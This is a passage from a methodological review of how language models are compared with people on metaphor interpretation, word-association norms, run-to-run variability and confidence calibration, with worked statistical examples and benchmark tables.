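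Neither of the 2025 control studies repeated the poetry test. Their criticisms apply mainly to tests with fixed options or templates, so they don't undermine this result much. A more direct challenge would have people and a current model interpret unpublished metaphors. The participants would be paid, and the raters would also see answers that merely reword the vehicle.

### Controls for each cue

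Other tests control for further cues, most simply through the wrong options. *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models* (2022) used metaphors such as "a bagpipe is a newborn baby". One wrong paraphrase called bagpipes delicate, which is true of babies but less apt for bagpipes. Another said that a bagpipe is a musical instrument, which is true but unrelated to the baby, so a model that prefers true sentences will choose this paraphrase.

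*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) uses MUNCH items with four choices. In one item, the model must decide whether "apocalyptic tones" means "apocalyptic language", "apocalyptic speeches", both or neither. Including "both" and "neither" prevents a model from succeeding just by picking the better of two candidates.

Some Fig-QA metaphors name the property they are about, such as a bear "the size of a whale". In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) had ChatGPT shorten these to sentences like "The bear is a whale" and checked the results by hand. Without the word *size*, a model has to work out which property of whales matters. Eight open models then judged whether a paraphrase was apt, a task where guessing would score 50%. Their accuracy ranged from 69.6% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 86.2% for Llama-3.1-70B, so the larger models could still usually judge correctly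 without the cue.

The table sets out the main cues and the controls that deal with them.

| How a model could score without interpreting the metaphor | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the reading that is the likelier sentence | A twin metaphor for which the other reading is right | Fig-QA |
| Say yes when the sentences share many words | Wrong sentences that share just as many | Figurative-NLI |
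| Match the property named in the metaphor | Remove the property word | Li and colleagues' short sentences |
| Pick a word similar to the metaphorical one | Wrong paraphrases chosen for their similarity | MUNCH |
| Pick any true statement about the topic | A true but irrelevant option | The bagpipe item |
| Call every odd sentence a metaphor | Odd literal sentences and ordinary metaphors | "The welcome is warm" |
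| Recall a published interpretation | Unpublished texts | Ichien and colleagues' poems |

No single test in the table has all of these controls. Adding a control can introduce a new cue. In Ye and colleagues' test, for example, the three reworded wrong answers made the right one stand out.

Li and colleagues also compared the models' activations on literal and metaphorical sentences, such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". The activations at the closing full stop strongly influenced whether the model labelled a sentence literal or metaphorical. Replacing a small part of those activations with values from the other kind of sentence flipped the label in about 80% of new cases for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the metaphors were everyday phrases like "a warm welcome", so the models were probably not just registering that a word looked out of place, though a model could recognise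 a metaphor without knowing what it means.

Newer tests also use images and video. *M3R-Bench* (2026) has 1,000 image-text pairs, 490 of them without a metaphor, so a model can't do well by always reporting one. Models must also identify what the metaphor describes, what it compares that to, and which evidence supports their answer. In *MetaphorVU* (2026), models interpret metaphors in videos. GPT-5 scored 63.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 63.8, while people's interpretations of a sample of 100 videos scored 83.4. GPT-5 trailed people by 11 to 32 points on each of the eight kinds of metaphor, but overall it scored seven points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so the gap may well have narrowed since.

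## Word associations, and why many runs are not many people

Listed options can reveal what a metaphor means, as in the wet-tissue item. The word-association task, also called free association, lists no options. People give the first word that a cue such as *beach* brings to mind.

Psychologists have used word-association tasks since the 1880s and have built large norms from them. More than 6,000 people contributed to the University of South Florida norms, the best-known English set according to *Modeling Abnormal Priming in Alzheimer's Patients with a Free Association Network*. The newer Small World of Words project collects associations in 20 languages, and its English norms have answers from 100 people for each of 12,282 cues.

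Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026), in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, describe how volunteers visit a website and enter up to three words for each of 14 to 18 cues. The German data collection ran from 2012 to 2025 and produced norms for 5,877 cues, with 55 sets of answers for each. The answers are not arbitrary, since the norms predict how quickly people recognize German words and how closely related they judge two words to be.

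In human norms, the answers to a cue come from different people, so their spread shows how people differ. To get comparable norms from a model, researchers usually repeat one prompt. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, gave each English cue to three models 100 times each, to match the 100 people who answered it. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reuses these data and also compares 100 repeats with about 100 people. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) ran three chains of associations at each of two temperatures and described this as "simulating multiple participants".

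### Variety and typicality

Abramski and colleagues did not report the temperature they used. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, asked for it without success, so they collected new associations. They sampled 500 cues from the English norms and kept 490. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B answered each cue 100 times at temperatures of 0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2. The researchers analyzed only the first word of each answer, for people and models alike.

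They measured variety by counting the different first words among the answers to each cue, then averaging over the 490 cues. For *beach*, people gave 30 different words, while at temperature 1 Mistral gave 17, Llama gave 4 and Qwen gave 1. Qwen answered *sand* all 100 times, and 47% of people gave that answer. Across all cues, people averaged 38.4 different words, compared with 14.5 for Mistral, 6.8 for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen.

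The measure is easy to understand but crude. It rises with the number of answers, so the comparison is fair only when people and models give equally many. A word that one person gave counts as much as a word that fifty gave, and a useless association counts as much as an unusual one. Abramski and colleagues found that their version of Mistral often answered *input* or *output*, apparently echoing the prompt, and these answers also raise the measured variety.

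Typicality measures how common a model's answers are among people. Let $S(c,r)$ be the share of people who gave the word $r$ first for the cue $c$. Rodriguez and colleagues compare that share with the average share of all the different words people gave for the cue, and divide by the standard deviation of those shares:

$$z(c,r) = \frac{S(c,r) - \bar{S}(c)}{\text{SD}(c)}.$$

A word nobody gave has a share of zero. The model's typicality for the cue is the average of $z$ over its 100 answers.

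Suppose that 50 of 100 people answer *sand*, 30 *sea*, 10 *sun* and 10 *towel*. The average share is 25% and the standard deviation is 16.6 points, so *sand* has a typicality score of 1.51, *sea* 0.30 and the other two −0.90. The average over the 100 people is 0.66. A model that always says *sand* scores 1.51, more than twice the human average. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model answers as a group of people does, and a model should be judged by how close its score is to the human average.

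| | Variety at temperature 0.3 | at 1 | at 2 | Typicality at temperature 0.3 | at 1 | at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 33.8 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 27.5 | 2.07 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.60 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| People (no temperature) | | 38.4 | | | 1.67 | |

Raising the temperature makes answers more varied and less typical. A model's most likely answers tend to be the ones people give most often, and a higher temperature makes them less likely. No setting gave a model both the variety and the typicality of people. At a temperature of 0.3, Mistral almost matched people's typicality but gave only 2.9 different words per cue. At 2, it came close to people's variety, but many of its words were ones that few or no people gave. Across all 490 cues, it used more different words at that setting than people did (9,749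 against 9,175).

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that larger models behave more like one prototypical person and smaller ones more like a group, but three models are too few to show this. Mistral's answers at temperature 1 were twice as varied as Llama's, although the two models are almost the same size. The training that turns a model into an assistant could also matter. Binz and colleagues found that it makes models less like people, and all three of these models had this training.

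People and models both tended to answer a rare cue with a more common word and an abstract cue with a more concrete one. *The truth is no diaper* (2025), a study of emotional words in Slovene, found that they differed more in the kinds of association they made. Models often gave synonyms or near synonyms and rarely switched to a different part of speech, while people's answers were much more varied.

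### What a repeated run measures

Running a model a hundred times on one prompt with the same settings estimates how likely it is to give each answer. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they all come from the same model.

If half of people answer *sand* to a question and the model does so in half its runs, the model predicts that share as well as a second group of people would, regardless of what causes the spread in its answers. But a person's answers can also be related across questions and over time. Someone who matches *roar* with a tower because both are big may well match *freedom* with a spaceship, and may do the same next month. Separate runs aren't connected in this way, so even if they reproduced every share perfectly, they couldn't show which people differ, how one person's answers go together, or how stable those answers are.

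In practice the shares are often wrong as well. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, studied how *even* and *only* change what a sentence suggests about someone's ability. "Only Mike can bake a cake" makes Mike sound skilled, while "Even Mike can bake a cake" makes him sound unskilled. They wrote 60 such sentences, and 108 people each rated the described person's ability from 1 to 5, using one of four layouts of the scale. Llama 3.3 70B rated every sentence 20 times in each layout at temperature 1, for 4,800 ratings in total.

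People's ratings averaged 2.07 for *even* and 4.31 for *only*, while the model's averaged 1.41 and 5.00. The model's ratings differed in the same direction as people's, but by more. All 2,400 of its ratings for *only* were the maximum. The results changed little in a further test of some of the sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2.

The temperature formula from the start of this report shows why. If the model gives the rating 5 a probability of 0.9999 and the rating 4 a probability of 0.0001, then at temperature 2 the software takes the square root of each and rescales them to sum to 1, and 5 still comes up 99% of the time. A higher temperature can only boost the probability that a model already gives to other answers. Brousse and Radpour conclude that variation across runs is noise around one fixed judgment, whereas variation across people comes from real differences in how they interpret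 a sentence.

Too little variation in the answers can also make a statistical test fail. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave six models a survey that 598 people had taken, running each prompt 190 times. Respondents rated on a six-point scale how strongly they would express emotions such as pride and guilt. The original researchers had used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. This test failed for the models because their answers varied so little within each group.

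Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured the spread with an effective number of options,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

which is 6 when answers fall evenly on six options and 1 when they all fall on one. It corrects a weakness of the simple count, because an option that only one person picks hardly adds to it. People effectively used about five of the six points and the models about three. Most models' answers were no more varied at higher temperatures. Qwen's were, but they moved further from the human pattern, so the extra spread was in the wrong places.

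A model's answers can also vary too much between runs. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, gave five models 50 questions in each of two experiments with invented Italian words. In the first, the models picked which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one. In the second, they picked the real word closer in meaning to an invented one. Each model answered each question three times, and the share of questions on which all three answers agreed ranged from 16% to 60%.

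With two options, three coin tosses would all agree on 25% of questions. The lowest figures, 16% and 20% for the reasoning model o4-mini, are no better than that. People also disagreed about these questions, typically splitting about 71 to 29. But two random halves of the participants produced similar splits (correlations of 0.85 and 0.90 after adjustment for group size), so the split among people on each question was stable.

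Chen and colleagues ran Minerva, a model trained largely on Italian, on their own computers and always took its most likely answer. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, yet in the table its answers matched across runs on only 49% to 58% of questions. Either something in the prompts changed between runs, such as which word was on the left, or the invalid answers Minerva sometimes gave counted as disagreement. If the position of the words did change, much of the apparent noise could come from a bias toward the word on one side.

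### Giving each run an identity

If repeating the same prompt simulates only one respondent, researchers can try to simulate many by describing a different person in each prompt. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) did this with a fluency task in which people have a minute to say as many words beginning with F as they can. They prompted each model once for each of 106 people, giving the person's age, education and number of correct words.

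The study covered 34 models in 45 configurations and kept the 21 that reliably produced about the requested number of words. The 106 people came up with 476 different words. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 across its 106 simulated people, and the least varied, Grok-4.1-fast, produced 62. The people and the models gave almost the same total number of words, about 1,790, so the amount of output doesn't explain the gap.

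Using several models didn't help. Qiu and colleagues built 1,000 mixed groups by picking a random model's answer for each person. These groups averaged 179 different words, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone. The models used many of the same words. For an average pair, about three quarters of the words in the smaller list were also in the larger one.

Qiu and colleagues warn that newer models don't necessarily give more varied answers. This was clearest for Anthropic's models, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 110 different words, fewer than half as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced more different words than GPT-4o at every reasoning setting.

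Richer descriptions have a different problem. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) wrote 471 profiles per simulation. Each profile described a personality, how much the person enjoyed thinking, and their level of cognitive reflection, which is the tendency to question a first, intuitive answer. Tests of reflection use trick questions, such as how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people say 27 cubic feet, although a hole contains no dirt.

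The simulated people answered personality questionnaires much as their profiles would predict. On the trick questions, all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's simulated people got full marks, including those whose profiles described them as unreflective. Three other models made some of the tempting mistakes, but 49% to 85% of their simulated people still got full marks, compared with fewer than 10% of real people. The profiles affected how the simulated people described themselves far more than how well they reasoned. Researchers who want varied word associations or metaphor choices from simulated people would have to check that the profiles affect answers on those tasks too.

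### A thousand runs counted as a thousand people

Suppose a researcher gives a model the question about *roar* 1,000 times and it picks the tower 570 times. (These numbers, like the ones that follow, are invented.) The usual formula for a survey of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{1000}} = 0.031,$$

so the researcher reports that 57% of 1,000 participants chose the tower, give or take 3 points. With 100,000 runs, the margin would be 0.3 points.

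The arithmetic is correct, but the margin only shows how far the result might move if the researcher sent the same prompt to the same model another 1,000 times. In a good survey, it would show how far the result might move with another 1,000 people.

Now suppose the researcher splits the 1,000 runs evenly among five versions of the question, with small changes in wording and the order of the options. The tower's shares are 57%, 31%, 66%, 48% and 73%. They average 55%, about the same as before, but their standard deviation is 16 points, and with only five versions the margin of error is about 20 points. The estimate therefore ranges from about 35% to 75%, and the model's choice depends on details that shouldn't matter. The first design couldn't reveal this uncertainty because it held those details fixed. Even the wider margin applies to only one model and one word.

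Most studies want a conclusion about a kind of item, such as big abstract ideas, and then the items are the sample. If the items differ from one another with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{item}}$, and the runs of one item differ with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the standard error of the average over $I$ items with $R$ runs each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{I R}}.$$

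Running each item more times reduces only the error from variation between runs, not the error from variation between items. Suppose a model picks the matching object two thirds of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points between items and 40 points between runs of the same item. With 30 items and one run each, the standard error is 8.6 points. Ten runs per item reduce it to 5.1, and a thousand reduce it only to 4.6. Asking 300 different items once uses the same number of runs as asking 30 items ten times, but reduces the standard error to 2.7.

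The same mistake is possible when the data include people. Chen and colleagues took each model's majority answer from three runs of a question and compared it with the answers of about 60 participants, which gave nearly 3,000 comparisons per experiment. In the second experiment, GPT-4o agreed with people 56.4% of the time when it was given no description of a participant. If the comparisons were independent, that would be seven standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. But the comparisons reused the model's answers to only 50 questions. Chen and colleagues used an analysis that allows for differences between questions and between participants, and the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055).

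Researchers should also report the choices behind their runs. Cummins (2025) argues in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* that social scientists have paid too little attention to how many decisions go into simulating human data. At the least, researchers should report the exact model version, temperature, prompt and number of runs, and fix these before seeing the results. Otherwise a researcher could try four temperatures and report the one that looks most human. In the association data, that could be Mistral at 0.3 for typicality and at 2 for variety.

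The order of the options and the wording should vary across runs, and the report should show the spread between versions separately from the spread between repeats. A single average would make a model that always picks the left-hand option look like one with no preference. Repeats show whether a result is stable, though a short series can miss a model's rarer answers. If a model gives some other answer 14% of the time, about one in twenty series of twenty runs will still contain only its usual answer. High agreement between runs is also weak evidence that the answers resemble people's, as the very stable but wrong metaphor ratings showed.

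### Scoring consistency

Run-to-run variation matters in its own right when questions have correct answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measure it in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models.

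The ordinary score is the chance of a correct answer on one try. If a model gets a question right on $c$ of its six runs, that is $c/6$. The stricter score is the chance that four runs, picked at random from the six, are all correct:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

Multiplying this over the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 picked answers are correct. Suppose a model answers each question six times and makes one mistake in the 24 tries. Its single-try score is 96%. But for the question it once got wrong, only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four runs avoid the mistake, so the family's score is 33%.

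| | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Some of the increase is arithmetic, because small error rates add up over 16 answers. Across the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

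Testing variants revealed failures that repeating one question would have missed, because failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the other three questions caused few failures. A researcher who tested only that variant would have reached the opposite conclusion about the skill from one who tested only the other three.

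Kelly and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling families rather than runs. For GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score, this gives a margin of 1.5 points. Treating its 3,264 runs as independent would have given about 0.5 points.

The scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. They also didn't measure how consistently people answer. Four people answered each original question once, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that made the final set. Someone with that accuracy whose mistakes fell at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about one time in five. People's mistakes may cluster on certain questions, which would raise that figure, but the researchers didn't ask anyone the same question more than once.

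## How sure models are, and how sure they say they are

One way to measure how sure a model is of its answer is to ask the same question many times. It takes less computation to ask once for both an answer and a confidence rating, as psychologists do with people. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 54 open-weight models. In most of them, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's ratings did, but the probabilities that the same models assigned to their answers did about as well as people's ratings. A model can therefore have information about whether it is right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

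### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person who says "80% sure" is right about 80% of those answers.

Type-2 AUROC ignores how high the ratings are and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, carries higher confidence than a wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Uninformative ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. (Psychologists call answering a question a type-1 task and judging one's own answer a type-2 task. The calculation is the one behind the ROC AUC of the size probes.)

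Suppose someone answers five questions:

| Question | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% |
| 2 | right | 80% |
| 3 | wrong | 70% |
| 4 | right | 60% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% |

Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The right answers at 90% and 80% confidence are both rated above both wrong ones, which gives four points. The right answer at 60% is rated below the wrong one at 70% and ties with the other, which gives half a point. The type-2 AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

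This person's confidence averages 72% and their accuracy is 60%, so they are 12 points overconfident. If they lowered every rating by 12 points, the two averages would match, but the AUROC would still be 0.75. Someone who gave the same answers and rated each one 60% would be perfectly calibrated, but their AUROC would be 0.5 and their ratings would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

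Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, whatever their sign:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$. With bins ten points wide, the person above has an ECE of 0.24, twice the average gap.

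### What models state and what their probabilities contain

CogBattery consists of text versions of 13 psychology tasks. Hou and colleagues compared models of 0.36 to 141 billion parameters with human data from each task's original study. In the confidence task, the models answered the same French two-choice questions as 181 people and rated how sure they were.

| | People | Average model |
|---|---|---|
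| Accuracy | .722 | .659 |
| Average stated confidence | .793 | .859 |
| Type-2 AUROC of stated confidence | .714 | .573 |

The models' confidence ratings were 20 points too high on average, and people's were 7 points too high. The AUROC was lower than people's in 47 of the 54 models. The models varied a lot, though, and only 21 were both less accurate and more confident than people. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the AUROC was only .026 below people's, which is well within the margin of error.

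Hou and colleagues then reran the 51 models that answer without reasoning first. They took the probabilities of the two options and divided each by their sum, much as Shaki and colleagues did with GPT-3's "yes" and "no". In 41 models, both options were regularly among the 20 most likely tokens, though the researchers chose the cutoff for "regularly" after the main analysis. In these models, the token probabilities had an AUROC of .763, compared with .569 for stated confidence on the same questions, and the probabilities did better in 39 of the 41. Across all 48 models where it could be calculated, the AUROC of the token probabilities was .705, so it is safer to say that they were about as good as people's ratings than that they were better.

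They conclude that the models have a signal of whether they are right but fall short in reporting it in words. That seems correct for the models, but the comparison with people is uneven because it sets models' probabilities against people's ratings. People may also know more than their ratings show, and nobody can read a person's probabilities.

In another task, the models learned an artificial grammar from examples, judged whether new strings of letters followed it, and bet one or two sweets on each judgment. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet, and 29 of those always bet low. Gemma 3 27B was right 86.7% of the time and always bet low. If a wrong bet loses as many sweets as a right one wins, a model that accurate should nearly always bet high.

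The bets seem to have had little to do with confidence. When Hou and colleagues labeled the amounts A and B and ran the task with the labels in both orders, 30 of 51 models picked the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for. Only seven reliably picked the same amount. The researchers had no figure for how many people always place the same bet, so this result can't be compared with human behavior.

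### The same effect with different mistakes

Models in CogBattery often respond to a change of condition in the same direction as people, and Cai and colleagues counted that alone as a replication. The sizes of the effects and the kinds of mistakes can still be very different from people's.

In the text version of the Stroop task, participants have to name an ink color given as a written label and ignore the color word. Models' accuracy fell from .926 when the label and word agreed to .555 when they conflicted, and people's fell from .976 to .925. In conflicting trials, models answered with the color word 37.6% of the time and people 4.2%. But the image-reading models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly showed the effect. In the text version, a model sees two color words and has to keep track of which one counts, which may be a different difficulty from the one people face. Among the nine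 largest models, the extra interference was small and could have been due to chance.

In the 2-back version of the n-back memory task, letters appear one at a time, and the participant responds MATCH if the current letter is the same as the one two places earlier. After G and V, for example, the correct response to *g* is MATCH. Some letters are lures, which repeat an earlier letter at the wrong distance. People and models both respond MATCH to lures more often than to ordinary non-matching letters, so checking only this effect would make the models look humanlike.

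Models answered MATCH for 32.8% of ordinary letters, while people did so for 7.1%. Models gave that answer only 4.8 percentage points more often for true matches than for lures, compared with 36.7 points for people. Only the three models that reason in writing separated matches from lures better than people did. Size didn't help, since seven of the nine largest models gave more false alarms than people.

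The models' false alarms can't be failures of memory in the usual sense, because the models could see every earlier letter and their own earlier answers. They also had no deadline, while people had to remember the letters and respond in time. In a word-list task, visible history made models look better than people. They recalled 13.5 of 16 words on the first try, compared with 7.2 for people, and then didn't improve, presumably because they could copy the list from the start.

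Hou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody gave the text versions to people, so any difference between people and models could come from the adaptation. Each model gave only one answer, at temperature 0, so response distributions can't be compared. The researchers also didn't check whether the models had seen the original materials, which are published, in training. The adaptation is least likely to have affected the confidence task, because people and models answered the same written questions.

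### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Earlier work on grammar also found a gap between what models state and the probabilities they assign. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing whether a model knows that *keys* takes a plural verb. One is to give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether *are* is a more likely next word than *is*. The other is to quote the phrase and ask, "What word is most likely to come next?" A model that could report its own probabilities perfectly would give the same result both ways.

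The researchers compared six models' word probabilities with the answers the models of the time gave when asked directly, on tasks that ranged from predicting a word to judging whether a sentence was good English. The probabilities nearly always scored better. When asked about grammar, models did better if they saw a good and a bad sentence together than if they judged one at a time. The further a question was from plain next-word prediction, the less the models' answers matched their probabilities.

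Hu and Levy relate this to the linguists' distinction between competence, a person's knowledge of a language, and performance, how they use it on a given occasion. They suggest that a model's probabilities for sentences correspond to competence and its replies to questions correspond to performance, so a wrong reply doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. The linguist Roni Katzir argued that a model's failures directly reflect its competence, because a person who slips can recover with more time and a model gains nothing from it. Hu and Levy answer that models often correct themselves when the prompt includes examples or when they write out their reasoning.

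Later studies have supported the difference between the methods more clearly than the advantage of probabilities:

- Kauf (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found that probabilities were more reliable than simple prompts for judging whether a described event is plausible. This was true of base models and of models trained to follow instructions.
- Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better on probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked.
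- Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether six small models infer "the movie is not excellent" from "the movie is good". Asking nearly always scored higher, and the two methods' results correlated only weakly.

Cho's result is weaker evidence for asking models directly than it seems. The probability method checked whether "The movie is not excellent" was a likely sentence after "The movie is good". People seldom spell out what they have just implied, so a model could make the inference and still give the sentence a low probability. When models compared two readings, the expected one was always option 1, so a model that always chose option 1 would have scored perfectly.

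Song and colleagues also tested whether a model has any special access to its own probabilities. Agreement between models' replies and their probabilities was low (a kappa of about 0.25), even though most models scored well on both. When two models differed only in the random numbers their training started from, one model's replies predicted the other's probabilities about as well as its own. The replies thus contain knowledge of grammar, but they don't seem to be reports of what that particular model would write.

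Researchers sometimes have to ask a model how it interprets a sentence because the probabilities it assigns to words can't show this. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) gives the example of an ambiguous pronoun. If *he* could mean John or Bill, the probability of *he* is the same for both readings.

The metaphor studies used both methods without comparing them. Yao and colleagues asked models which object suited *roar*, and Mangiaterra and colleagues read GPT-2's probabilities after "Boredom is a". On this evidence, reading probabilities suits a small base model like GPT-2, and asking the model may be fairer to a large recent one. Another advantage of asking is that researchers do the same with people.

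### The same answer under different prompts

Reading probabilities is also difficult because a token's probability depends on all the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt under which they measured the answer's probability.

The probability of the model's answer had an average AUROC of .568 when it was measured after the bare question, and .757 when it was measured in the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence scored .702, so it beat only the probabilities measured after the bare question. The average probability also rose from .149 after the bare question to .732 in the original prompt. Telling the model to give only a short answer was enough to remove most of the difference, probably because a chat model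 asked a bare question tends to start with a full sentence.

This matters less for CogBattery than it might seem, because Hou and colleagues took the probabilities from the same prompt that produced the answers, and the models chose between listed options. Kim and Kang found that when models choose between listed options, the prompt never changed which measure had the higher AUROC.

The confidence that models state is also unstable. In a further test, Kim and Kang supplied answers and had the models rate their confidence in each one. Ratings for two correct spellings of the same answer differed by 11 points on average, and a correct answer was rated only 6 points higher than a plausible wrong one.

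The language of the questions may also affect the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two on multiple-choice questions in English and several African languages. Their calibration errors were about equal in English, but in the African languages the error was .561 for stated confidence and .429 for token probabilities. CogBattery's questions were in French, so its gap might be smaller in English.

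### Four confidence measures

Confidence can be measured by the share of a model's responses that give the same answer, the probabilities it assigns to tokens, the confidence ratings it states, or the wagers it makes. Each measure can mislead in a different way.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | How far people agree, or how firmly a model favors an answer under one prompt | People who are each certain can still split evenly |
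| Token probability | A fine-grained value for every option from one query | It changes with the prompt |
| Stated rating | A number that people and any chat model can give | Models' ratings bunch near the top and depend on wording |
| Wager | Whether confidence affects a choice | A model may prefer a label, and two bets make a coarse scale |

The score C in the size study belongs in the first row.

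A token probability reflects more than certainty. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes it as a measure of fluency, which depends on how natural the wording is to the model as well as how good the answer is. A correct answer with an unusual spelling can therefore have a low probability.

Using coarse wagers can change a person's AUROC even when their confidence stays the same. Suppose the person with the five answers had to bet high or low, and bet high whenever they felt at least 70% sure. The two right answers they were most sure of would tie with the wrong answer at 70%, and their AUROC would drop from 0.75 to 0.58.

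The measures also disagree when applied to the same models. In CogBattery, the median within-model correlation between stated confidence and token probability was only .16. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected stated confidence ratings from 33 models on 1,500 exam questions. Twenty of those models had also taken a separate test in which they decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. Their scores on that test did not correlate with how well their ratings separated right from wrong answers (rank correlation .00). The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the mismatch.

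Two measures of a model's confidence can both be informative even when they disagree. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence was much worse calibrated than a measure based on token probabilities. Yet each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other.

Neither calibration nor type-2 AUROC works for the roar question, since no object is the right answer. A researcher could instead ask people how sure they are of their choice and check whether the most confident people pick the same object a month later. Similarly, the researcher could check whether a model's high confidence predicts the same choice when the wording and the order of the objects change.

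### People are not a fixed standard

People's AUROC of .714 in CogBattery comes from one set of questions. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots five tasks and found that people's scores varied a great deal. They used whichever free chatbot versions were current, so the chatbots changed between tasks.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Google's chatbot |
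|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting American football results | .52 | .55 | .60 |
| Predicting Oscar winners | .58 | .75 | .58 |
| Guessing what a sketch shows | .79 | .76 | .74 |
| Difficult trivia | .50 | .57 | .62 |
| Trivia about an unnamed university | .52 | .54 | .58 |

On difficult trivia, people's ratings were no better than random. Models matched or beat people on most of these tasks, so the human advantage in CogBattery doesn't hold in general.

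Results on the sketches also show how much calibration and ranking can differ. Google's Gemini identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong guesses, was still .74, although that figure rests on very few correct guesses. People estimated their own scores more accurately after doing the task, while ChatGPT's estimates became less accurate.

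Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, put 60 general-knowledge questions to 87 people in Japan and ran GPT-4 on them 87 times. On two-choice and open-ended questions, GPT-4's AUROC was close to people's. On four-choice questions it was .40, compared with people's .76, which means that GPT-4 tended to be surer of its wrong answers than its right ones. But GPT-4 got 88% of the 20 four-choice questions right, so it made only two or three mistakes per run. Its AUROC also varied much less between runs than people's did between individuals. GPT-4 was probably making the same few mistakes with full confidence each time, so even 87 runs are too little evidence for a general finding about four-choice questions.

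A better AUROC doesn't always mean better self-knowledge either. Cacioli compared successive models on questions the older model had got wrong with high confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher AUROC than Opus 4.1 partly because it was less sure of the mistakes it still made. AUROC improved even more from Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, but mainly because the newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly. Its confidence still averaged 91% on its new mistakes.

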